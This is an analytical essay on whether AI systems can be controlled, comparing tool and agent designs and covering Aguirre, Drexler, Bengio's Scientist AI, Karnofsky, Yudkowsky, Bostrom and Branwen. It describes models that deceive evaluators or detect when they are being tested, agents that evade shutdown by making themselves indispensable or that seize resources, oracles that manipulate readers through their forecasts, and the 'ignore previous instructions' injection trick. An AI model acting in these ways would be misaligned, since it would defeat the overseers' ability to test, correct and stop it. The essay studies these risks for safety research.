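A guarantee has to state a probability of failure. Testing is one way to support that figure, but rare failures require many tests. Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI travel agent makes an unauthorised payment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 bookings. If the agent makes none in *n* independent test bookings, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The developer would therefore need about 30,000 test bookings with no unauthorised payments, or about 3 million for a limit of one in a million. Even at one in a million, agents that made 10 million bookings a day would make about ten unauthorised payments a day.

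The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass all 3 million and still be unsafe. Aguirre reports in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that in some evaluations, even relatively passive systems have deliberately deceived the evaluators about their goals and capabilities. Granting such a model less autonomy would limit the damage it could do, but it wouldn't make the test results more trustworthy.

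### Proving that a limit holds

Formal verification avoids this problem by replacing tests with a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input. Aguirre takes the idea of applying it to AI from Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, David Dalrymple and other researchers.

For example, a developer could enforce the budget of 1,500 euros for the Lisbon trip by putting a small program between the model and the bank, rather than relying on the model to respect the budget. The program stores the total spent so far, *S*, which starts at zero. When the model requests a payment of *a* euros, the program makes the payment and adds *a* to *S* only if *S* + *a* ≤ 1,500.

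The proof is by induction. *S* starts at zero, which is within the limit. Suppose *S* is within the limit before some request. If the program refuses the request, *S* stays the same. If it pays, *S* becomes *S* + *a*, which the program has just checked is within the limit. Either way *S* is still within the limit, so no sequence of requests can push it above 1,500 euros.

This proof doesn't depend on the neural network, so it holds however capable the model is. This makes scaffolds a promising place to start, and Aguirre lists wrappers among the programs that AI-powered proof software might make it possible to verify. But the proof covers only payments that pass through the program. It doesn't show that the hotel exists, that the bank won't add a fee, or that the model cannot find a second credit card or talk the traveller into raising the limit.

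The program here is short and its property is simple. Longer programs are harder to verify because the proof has to cover every way their parts can interact. A large neural network is harder still because it consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, with no human-written steps for a proof to follow. Stating what to prove is also difficult. A spending limit can be written as an inequality, but nobody has a precise definition of "does not manipulate the user", and someone would still have to write one even if AI could find longer proofs.

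Verification also has a theoretical limit. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop running, and related results rule out a universal test for harmful behaviour. Engineers can still prove things about a program they have designed for that purpose. Aguirre therefore expects that verified AI would need quite different architectures from today's.

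*Human Control* (2023) shows that even proving a person can shut the system down would not be enough. An agent can obey every shutdown instruction and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that a careful person has good reason not to give the instruction. A hospital could likewise come to depend on a passive diagnostic model, even though the model takes no action.

### Building capable systems from limited parts

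Suppose a laboratory builds one of Aguirre's composite systems to look for a new antibiotic. One narrow model proposes molecules, another estimates how toxic they are, and a general model of modest ability summarises the research on the best candidates. Ordinary software passes the results along and rejects any molecule on a list of banned compounds. A chemist then decides which of the remaining molecules to make.

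Aguirre accepts that some parts may be black boxes. AI components might communicate more efficiently in a form people can't read, but he would give up that efficiency to keep the system understandable. He cites Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and the Open Agency Architecture of Dalrymple and others as detailed versions of the idea. Such systems might take more engineering than one enormous network, so he sees caps on computation as a way to make them competitive.

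Aguirre intends a composite to be highly general and capable, so whether it is in the triple intersection depends on the chemist's role. If the laboratory replaces her with a rule that orders the top candidate from a supplier, the system runs the search by itself, even though none of the models has changed. Removing an approval step is easy, so under Aguirre's legal test for autonomy, the composite may have been in the triple intersection even while the chemist was making the decisions.

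The composite design still helps with control because the laboratory can inspect what passes between the parts, give each part only the permissions it needs, and replace one that performs badly. A single large network offers fewer places to do this. But the chemist's understanding of the composite system is limited. If the toxicity model systematically underestimates the toxicity of one family of molecules, its low scores won't show her the error.

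### Why a superintelligent agent would be different

Aguirre would not build superintelligent agents. His later paper *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute released in November 2025, argues that people could not control such agents, whether or not they were aligned with human values. He had earlier explained the difference between alignment and control to Clearer Thinking with the example of parents, who try hard to keep their children safe but are not under the children's control. An employee may disagree with the boss about everything and still follow instructions.

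*Control Inversion* lists five requirements for meaningful control: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. If an AI system ran a power grid, the operators would have to understand why it reroutes electricity. They would also need to be able to tell it to put hospitals first, forbid it to cut off a district, cancel a particular switching order, and turn it off.

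*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) has a similar but looser scheme of comprehension, instruction and control. It defines control as the ability to keep or regain control of a situation, for example by unplugging the system, when people fail to understand or instruct it in the normal way. Shutdown can therefore partly make up for poor understanding. Aguirre requires comprehensibility as well, but *Keep the Future Human* describes today's AI systems as "largely unexplainable", so most current chatbots already fail his test unless comprehensibility comes in degrees.

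Aguirre gives three arguments that a superintelligent agent could not meet the requirements. One is that control is adversarial, so people would be in conflict with something faster and more strategic than them, and would lose whatever constraints they had initially placed on it. This argument draws on the older idea that almost any goal gives a competent agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

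*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a possible exception. A sufficiently capable agent might conclude from its own reasoning that keeping human trust is worthwhile, and accept constraints it could overcome. The paper offers little reassurance about this, since even emergency powers designed to be temporary have tended to expand when the conditions restraining them weakened. Even if the agent did accept the constraints, people would be relying on its continued agreement, which is closer to alignment than to control.

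Another argument is that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned agent if it works much faster than they do. Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of the company, so that the company gets through 400 hours, or more than two weeks, during one eight-hour night. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive". In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how well-meaning employees would find ways to work around the boss because they could not keep waiting for answers. The argument is strong because it does not depend on any employee being disloyal.

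Aguirre had made the same point more starkly in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, where he compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summarises as requiring a controller to have as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. This is too strict as a general rule, since a driver has far fewer controls than a car has moving parts but can still manage its speed and direction. But the law does suggest that control gets harder as a system affects more outcomes that people care about, which is also a reason to prefer narrow systems.

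The remaining argument is that developers may not use even the controls that exist, because companies race each other, customers save money by delegating more, and autonomous systems might spread beyond anyone's reach. *Control Inversion* allows that formally verified systems whose capability grows slowly might be controllable, but Aguirre thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. In the earlier chapter he says that the impossibility of control only "approaches" a mathematical fact, partly because he hopes such systems might work. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that advanced AI cannot be *fully* controlled, which is compatible with useful partial control.

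### What the argument implies about tools

Even if Aguirre is right about superintelligent agents, it doesn't follow that people can control all other AI systems. A drunk driver who speeds on an icy road will probably crash, but a sober driver who speeds on the same road may crash too. Aguirre avoids this mistake by giving separate reasons for trusting passive, narrow and weak systems. But readers of his diagram could easily make it, because the diagram marks only one region as forbidden.

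Removing a property shows which of his arguments still apply. Without autonomy, the adversarial argument is much weaker, since a system that takes no actions can resist people only through what it tells them. The pressure to delegate remains, because a company that benefits from an AI system's advice will be tempted to let the system act on it.

The argument from incommensurability is the most troublesome for Aguirre's proposal. In a note to the same chapter, he asks how anyone could meaningfully control something they can neither understand nor predict. The same question applies to a superintelligent oracle, yet he counts "smart and general" oracles among the tools worth building. If he replied that users are free to ignore an oracle's answers, he would be conceding that unpredictability is not enough to make a system uncontrollable. AlphaGo, the Go program that he describes as very controllable,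 suggests the same. Its developers could not predict its moves, or they would have played as well as it did. They could still control it without fully understanding its play, because it could only place stones on a board and they could turn it off.

*Control Inversion* also leaves a gap at the lower end of the triple intersection, because it is about superintelligence. Aguirre's legal tests already count a system as strong in all three properties at about expert level, where he thinks it could be manageable. He would stop there mainly because he expects competition and self-improvement to soon push such systems further. This is a forecast about what people and AI systems would do next, and he grants that the progression is "not a law of nature".

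*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats control as a matter of degree, defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, even if the AI gains none. Suppose every supermarket in a country orders food on the advice of the same forecasting model, and it makes a large mistake. Shelves could be empty across the country even though the model is narrow and passive and anyone can switch it off. Aguirre would call this a risk that institutions have to govern rather than a loss of control over AI. That distinction is reasonable, but it means a society could keep control of each of its tools and still lose control of things it cares about, such as its food supply.

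A passive general system is therefore the best candidate for control without a large loss of ability, since a narrow system gives up breadth and a weak one gives up competence. To make such a system harder to turn into an agent, Aguirre suggests training "myopic" models with deliberately poor planning ability, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the system less useful, for example to a scientist who needs help planning the next experiment.

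## The case for general intelligence without agency

Developers can build a capable passive system only if general AI can be highly competent without agency. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that it can. Two later works reached similar conclusions, but the three disagree about what developers would have to leave out. Karnofsky would leave out the step in which a program carries out its own plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks developers can do without a single agent that does everything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes leaving out any preference about how the world turns out.

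### Showing a plan instead of carrying it out

Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, which hoped to design a "Friendly" AI agent with safe goals. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. In his Google Maps example, the program scores each route on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the one with the best score. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get the driver to accept the route.

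He then compares two simple programs. Both calculate which action *A* would maximise a parameter *P*, given data *D*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what *A* is, its probable intermediate effects, and which other actions scored well. For the Lisbon trip, *D* would be the available fares and room prices, and *P* might be value for money within the budget.

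Programmers can choose the tool version whenever the calculation is a separate step. Karnofsky thought this was true of nearly all software at the time. For example, the computer Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

One objection was that a system may need more data to score its options, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its data set, *D*, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report which data and why, and people can later automate the collection steps that have proved safe. Another objection was that a self-improving AI would inevitably become an agent. Karnofsky thought a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool.

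Karnofsky was least certain of his premise that intelligence works by listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any of them. He found it intuitive but was "not highly confident" of it. Language models have since been built differently, with no scoring step written by developers. The model does the calculation, and the software around it, called a scaffold, executes the actions. A developer can still leave out execution, as in the travel system that only lists options. But Karnofsky also expected a tool to show its reasoning transparently, which a language model does not do. Its explanation of why it chose a hotel may not match the computation that produced the choice.

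### General capability from many services

Drexler starts from the fact that companies already sell AI as services, such as translation, image recognition and search. In his view, general intelligence could belong to a collection of services rather than to any single system, an arrangement he calls comprehensive AI services. The collection has to include services that develop new services, because otherwise it could only perform a fixed list of tasks.

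Suppose a hospital wants software to detect a rare eye disease. One AI service interprets the request and asks how many false alarms the hospital can tolerate. Others propose a design, train the detector, test it, and monitor it in use. The hospital receives a program that only reads eye scans. An engineering firm might use the same development services to get a program that checks bridge designs. Together, the services could meet almost any request, though no single service could, and none would need long-term goals of its own.

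Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. Because the research consists of human tasks, AI can gradually automate it if AI can gradually automate every human task. When he wrote in 2019, programs already searched for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. Better tools would help researchers build still better tools, so AI could improve recursively without an agent that rewrites its own code. This removes the self-improving agent from Aguirre's forecast of runaway progress, but progress could still be as fast. Drexler argues that people could guide and monitor the research from outside its central loop without slowing it down.

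He uses translation to show that a system can have broad knowledge without a broad range of actions. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but it would still only turn one text into another. Optimising it for quality and efficiency would leave it no spare computation for anything else. Such a system would probably be narrow under Aguirre's generality test, which measures breadth by tasks rather than knowledge.

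Drexler presents comprehensive AI services as both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast has held up only partly. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents, aiming to create virtual employees that could do practically any job. Drexler's model allows agents as one kind of product, but he claims that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value beyond what services provide, a claim the essayist Gwern Branwen had already disputed. The recommendation could still be right, since companies or governments could choose bounded services even if agents sell better.

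Drexler accepts that the services could help malicious users or help someone build a dangerous agent. He also thinks researchers need to study the conditions under which a collection of passive services might start to behave like an agent.

### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. They are separate from intelligence, since a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal.

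A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to match its data is not, but it has a preference of sorts if its developer weights errors on one class twice as heavily as errors on another. A language model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed, but developers usually make it goal-directed by then training it to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. Even without that training, a scaffold can use the model in a goal-directed way by putting a goal in its input and prompting it for the next action.

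The paper claims that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the loss-of-control dangers it describes, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. Its proposed design, the Scientist AI, is meant to have no goal-directedness and very limited affordances, since its only output is a probability. Restricting one pillar would be enough in theory, but the design restricts two in case one restriction fails.

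This analysis partly overlaps with Aguirre's. Both include intelligence, but this one has no pillar for generality, and it splits much of what Aguirre calls autonomy into affordances and goal-directedness. The Scientist AI would be strong in generality and intelligence, which would put it in RT-2. The difference between the two analyses matters most for a system that takes no actions but has goals about the effects of its answers. Such a system would count as passive under Aguirre's test, but Bengio and colleagues would not consider it safe, because it could choose its answers for their effect on the reader.

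### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

Current language models learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards for answers people like. Bengio and colleagues think both methods can give a model goals that nobody intended. People write to pursue their own goals, so a model that imitates them learns to produce goal-directed text. A model rewarded for winning approval may learn to flatter or deceive.

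A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain the text. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025, describes how developers would prepare the training data. They would record measurements, the output of executed programs and proven mathematical results as facts, and everything else as something a particular person said in a particular context. If someone predicts that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035, the dataset would record as fact that this person made the prediction, and the AI would have to estimate whether the prediction is true. LawZero expects this to weaken the common trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, because the system would treat the command as words somebody wrote.

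The design combines a world model, which generates theories that would explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues compare the two components to the rules of the board game Go and the skill of playing it. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. They expect that a description of how the world works will similarly be much simpler than the skill of answering questions about it. Once the system has good theories, it can generate its own practice examples from them, so it would need less real data.

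The world model would weight each theory by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". P(theory) is the theory's weight before the system sees any data, and it halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. P(data | theory) measures how well the theory predicts the data. If two theories fit the data equally well but one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

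To answer a question, the inference machine averages over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The symbol Σ means that the system adds up the products for all the theories. Theories that fit the evidence better contribute more to the answer. If the system instead picked a single theory, it would be overconfident whenever the evidence left several possibilities open.

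No computer could list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. In principle, the approximation gets closer to the correct probability as the developer uses more computation. Bengio and colleagues see this as an advantage over current systems, which they believe tend to become more deceptive with scale. But researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in specific fields, and nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest AI models.

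### A guardrail based on several theories

A Scientist AI could also check the actions of an agent. Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant and proposes heating a reactor by 10 degrees to speed up production. According to one theory, the catalyst is stable at the higher temperature and the chance of a dangerous leak is 0.001. According to another, the catalyst breaks down and the chance is 0.2. The evidence gives the stable-catalyst theory a weight of 0.7 and the breakdown theory a weight of 0.3. The average probability of harm is

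0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0607, or about 0.061.

A system that used only the more likely theory would report a risk of 0.001, about 60 times less than the average. A more cautious guardrail would use the highest risk given by any plausible theory, which is 0.2. If the plant's owner sets a limit of 0.1, a guardrail that uses the average would allow the change, while the more cautious one would block it. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be able to reject an action that is dangerous on only some plausible interpretations of a safety rule, so their proposal is closer to the more cautious version.

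The cautious bound needs a definition of "plausible". Without one, a far-fetched theory with a weight of one in a billion could stop the plant from doing anything. Suppose the owner ignores theories with a weight below 0.05. The breakdown theory, at 0.3, is well above that cutoff. If its weight were 0.04, however, the bound would drop from 0.2 to 0.001, even though the theory would still have a 1 in 25 chance of being right on the evidence. People therefore have to set the cutoff by judging how much risk is acceptable.

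The system could also help the plant's engineers find out which theory is right. An experiment is useful if the theories predict different results. Suppose the engineers heat a small sample of the catalyst, which has a 95% chance of surviving under the stable-catalyst theory and a 20% chance under the breakdown theory. If the sample survives, the theories' weights change from 0.7 and 0.3 to about 0.92 and 0.08, and the average risk falls from 0.061 to about 0.017. The cautious bound is still 0.2, so the engineers would need more evidence to meet a strict guardrail. Bengio and colleagues think a non-agentic system could speed up science in this way, with people running the experiments.

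All of this assumes that the world model has generated the breakdown theory. If it has not, both the average and the cautious bound are 0.001. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start the system with every existing scientific theory, which helps with known dangers but not with new ones. They also say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent might find a danger or loophole that the guardrail misses. A guardrail for the strongest agents would therefore require a model about as strong as the ones those agents use.

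### What LawZero has built

LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its backers include the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre directs. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a system at the scale of the largest models. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a similar immediate goal of building a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models.

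Its main result so far is a mathematical safety case for the Predictor, the part of the system that estimates probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that Bengio led, sets out the argument, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises it. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to coordinate dishonest answers across many separate questions. Training would never reward it for this and would penalise the inaccurate probabilities involved. Under stated assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is therefore extremely small.

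Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a theory with a hidden agenda would have to be longer than an honest one. An elaborate agenda would take many extra bits to write down, so the theory would start with a very low prior probability. This makes hidden goals less likely if the network approximates the ideal calculation. The argument is weaker for a network that has learned something else, and the researchers say the threat needs more study.

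The safety case also covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents that use the Predictor as a component. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the safety case's assumptions.

There is much less experimental work. LawZero lists one experimental paper among its research, and that paper tests other developers' models. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while they processed one sentence, by switching off some of the activity or adding random noise. They then asked each model which sentence it had been processing when the disturbance occurred. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one kind of disturbance in training and the other when running a model, so a model that can distinguish them might detect whether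 it is in training. This is relevant to safety testing in general, but it is not evidence that a Scientist AI works.

LawZero's list includes no test of a trained Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. As of late 2026, the Scientist AI was therefore a detailed design with a conditional safety argument, and it was still unclear whether it could be as capable as ordinary language models.

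### Predictions that make themselves true

A system that only makes predictions can still change the world, because people act on its predictions. Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. Depositors stay calm if the published figure is below 30%, which makes the true probability 5%, but otherwise they rush to withdraw their money, which makes it 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, but publishing 90% would probably destroy the bank. An AI with the goal of making the bank fail could publish that figure without losing accuracy.

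LawZero's main answer is a training rule called consequence-invariance, which says that the training signal must not depend on anything the Predictor's outputs cause. Developers would score the Predictor against a fixed dataset, which its forecasts cannot change, so it would never earn a reward for causing a bank run. This removes an incentive to prefer one forecast over another, but it doesn't determine which one the Predictor should give.

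Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about a world in which the forecast has no effect. The user could ask how likely the bank is to fail if the computer deletes the forecast before anyone reads it. The only answer is then 5%. But an answer about that world may not hold in the real one. If the bank were weaker and the answer were 40%, publishing it would cause a run and the forecast would be too low. The researchers therefore propose that a second copy of the AI estimate the effects of releasing the answer, without changing the answer.

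Questions with impossible conditions also pose a mathematical problem. The probability of *Y* given *X* is P(*X* and *Y*) / P(*X*). If *X* is impossible, this becomes 0/0 and no answer is more correct than another, so a hidden goal could influence which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail reject questions with impossible or extremely improbable conditions. This could make their own method harder to use as the system becomes more popular, because a world in which nobody saw its forecasts would be very improbable once every bank and newspaper relied on them.

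### Plans that are dangerous once people follow them

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong doubts that a superintelligent tool would be much safer than an agent. He imagines asking one to prevent human suffering. Its plans would look more like lists of laboratories to fund, programs to run and politicians to email than an easy choice between killing everyone and curing all diseases. The user would have to rely on the tool's summary of each plan, so safety would depend on the standard the tool uses to judge summaries. If a good summary is one that people later agree was good, a plan that manipulates people into agreeing would score well.

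Armstrong also argues that plans people would abandon halfway would score badly because they are ineffective. Even if the tool doesn't want anything, its best-scoring plans would be ones that people don't want to stop, at least until it is too late. Many would also involve building an agent or giving the tool more control, since a superintelligent AI is useful for almost any goal.

Drexler replies that a system can optimise advice for its results without optimising it to be accepted. Suppose plan X would be worth 100 if people carried it out, but there is only a 10% chance that they would agree to it. Plan Y would be worth 40, but it is so appealing that the chance is 90%. A system that ranks plans by the expected effect of showing them to people gives X a score of 10 and Y a score of 36, so it favours Y. A system that ranks them by their value if carried out favours X. Developers can therefore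 avoid rewarding persuasion by using the second method. Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems with appealing messages.

This answers Armstrong's point about seduction better than his point about summaries. If the system's measure of value omits something, such as human freedom, a plan that destroys it can still rank first, and the user has to notice the problem. Karnofsky's tool would help by listing side effects and alternatives, but only if the user could understand them.

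A Predictor avoids part of the problem because it judges statements instead of proposing plans, and LawZero adds a guardrail for dangerous questions. In one example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before showing this number, the system estimates the chance of serious harm if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, as it does here with a 30% chance of harm, the system returns "no prediction". A clever user might still learn something from the refusal, because the system would have less reason to withhold the answer if the steps were certain to fail.

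Bengio and colleagues concede that risks return if users ask a Scientist AI for plans of action. A system that looks for plans likely to succeed might behave much like one that maximises a reward and find loopholes in its safety rules.

### An oracle in a loop

A user can also turn an oracle into an agent by querying it repeatedly. Suppose a short program queries a Scientist AI for the trade a successful investor would make next. The program makes the trade, adds the result to its record, and queries again. The Scientist AI only answers questions and keeps no memory between them, but the program supplies a memory and a way to act, and the user supplies the goal. The combination therefore has all three pillars of agency.

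Bengio and colleagues say that people could turn their design into an agent with this loop, deliberately or by accident. As a technical safeguard, they propose that the guardrail check each question and answer. But limiting the risk of each step may not be enough. If every step has an independent 0.001 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The guardrail would have to consider what the whole sequence could lead to, which is harder if the program reveals only one step at a time.

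LawZero's more recent approach accepts some loops but controls where the agency is. In its 2026 design, the wider system can search and use tools through ordinary code that people can audit, while the Predictor remains without goals. LawZero calls this "explicit agency", as opposed to "implicit agency" hidden inside a neural network, and is researching agentic versions of the system. This is a weaker position than leaving out agency altogether, but engineers can read a goal in a program, change it, or stop the loop, and they can't yet do the same with a goal that a network has learned.

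Readable code doesn't help if the person running it wants a dangerous agent. Anyone with a copy of the Predictor could write their own loop and leave out the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot solve this problem, and call for security, legislation and international treaties. Karnofsky similarly argued in 2012 that security was the right response to programmers who might launch an agent to get ahead of their rivals. He thought people willing to ignore obvious dangers for power were unlikely to use a safer design.

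## The case that tools will be turned into agents

Karnofsky's remedy, security, may not be enough, because careful companies as well as reckless people have reasons to turn tools into agents. An agent can finish a job without waiting for anybody, and it may learn more by trying things out than by studying a fixed set of data. Yudkowsky raised part of this objection in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Gwern Branwen later turned it into a general prediction that agents would outcompete tools.

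### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky argued that a tool should be the "default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all software could already run as one. Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a very capable tool would raise many of the same design problems as an agent, and that programmers would not build tools by default. He did not claim that a tool was impossible or that an agent would be safer.

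Hard problems have too many possible actions for Karnofsky's tool to score them all, so a real program has to search selectively. Even a route planner takes shortcuts in its search, and the faster ones don't guarantee the best route. The results a user sees therefore depend on the search method as well as on what the user wants.

Yudkowsky's example of a hard search was the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a computer algorithm that could solve any position in 20. A tool that solved such problems better than people do would have to do original computer science and write its own programs, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

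The last step, explaining the plan to the user, is also difficult. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could reward the tool for plans that users understand or like, but then it would choose its words for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky thought the instruction to only make suggestions would remain "just more English" until somebody wrote down the mathematics for it.

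Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more concrete procedure based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would compute the best policy for AIXI, then use fixed routines with no goals of their own to print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and carry out the policy by other means. They could then learn from experiments instead of perfecting a theory of safe goals first.

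Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts and optimises only its own sensory data. Its internal model might represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or in a form no programmer would recognise. Nobody knew how to give such a system a goal about the outside world, let alone how to ask it what a policy would do to, say, a hospital.

Yudkowsky also doubted that software usually consults people. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without a person's approval. People notice the programs that consult them, but these are a small part of all software. A factory robot could display each movement for a worker to approve, but that would defeat the purpose of buying it. In his view, programmers include human advice when it is worth the trouble, which it usually isn't.

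### Bostrom on tools that search

In a passage that Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom called it infeasible to make general intelligence unnecessary by extending ordinary software to more and more tasks. He argued that a modern economy contains too many tasks, and that some would change before anyone finished the programs for them. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would be much more valuable, especially if one of those tasks was writing software. Drexler's later proposal partly answers this argument, because it includes services that develop new services.

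A powerful tool might also start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it. Suppose a shipping company asks for a timetable that cuts fuel use by 20%. A simple program would try many timetables and keep the best. A more sophisticated one would also plan its own search, including what data to collect and how to use the available processors. Bostrom worried that such a program might find that it was more likely to succeed if it first acquired more computers and removed anyone who could interrupt it. Carrying out that plan could be catastrophic. He concluded that it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see which criteria would determine its behaviour.

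The argument depends on what kind of program the tool is. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, suggests Bostrom assumed a powerful tool would be a search process. A tool could instead take a person's plan and describe its main consequences. It would select descriptions for their accuracy, not for their effect on the world, much like the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues later proposed. The shipping program also needs some way to acquire computers. If it can only write a timetable, it can't act on a dangerous idea about how to search.

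A simpler problem, according to the same guide, is that a tool keeps a person involved in every decision. If people are slow and scarce compared with AI, their employers will want to automate the decisions as well.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

Branwen's first argument is economic. He says that people want to arrive at their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. An agent that delivers the result is therefore worth more to them than a tool that gives advice, unless the agent is considerably worse.

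Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm where human oversight causes half of the delay can at most double its speed, however fast its software becomes.

The incentive to remove the person grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI system at an insurance company takes five minutes to prepare a decision on a claim, and an employee takes another five to check it. Without the check, each claim would take half as long. If a later system prepares the decision in five seconds, a claim takes 305 seconds with the check and 5 without it, so removing the employee makes the process 61 times faster. The insurer could reduce the delay by hiring more people to check claims in parallel,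 but it would have to pay their wages. Hiring more people wouldn't help a trading firm, because each trade has to happen before the price moves.

People can also make the results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that different programs suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made human mistakes, even slips of the mouse. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings. But chess is unusually well suited to automation because the rules never change and the board contains all the relevant information. By contrast, an insurance employee may know that a storm flooded a particular street even if the file doesn't mention it.

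A tool can become more like an agent without gaining new actions. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then adopted reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its choices, so that its recommendations accounted for what viewers did afterwards. According to a talk that Branwen cites, this was YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years. The viewer still decides whether to click, so the system looks passive, but it now selects recommendations partly for how they change the viewer's later behaviour.

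Branwen accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He claims only that there will always be pressure to adopt them. This makes his prediction plausible but hard to refute, because a long delay would be consistent with it.

### Learning by choosing

Branwen also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose its data, computations and experiments.

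Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If it tests samples at evenly spaced temperatures, it needs about 1,000 of them to find the answer within one degree. A system that chooses each test based on the last result can start at 500 degrees. If the sample survives, the system tries 750, and it keeps halving the remaining range. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, for an error of ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Branwen cites this result for a toy problem, and the gains on messier problems are often much smaller.

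AlphaGo shows the benefit on a larger scale. It reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games. Good players avoid certain terrible moves, for example, so a program trained only on their games may not have learned how to respond to one. Similarly, a robot arm cannot learn to grip a cup from a record of random movements, because hardly any of them end in a grip. It has to try a movement, see what happens and adjust.

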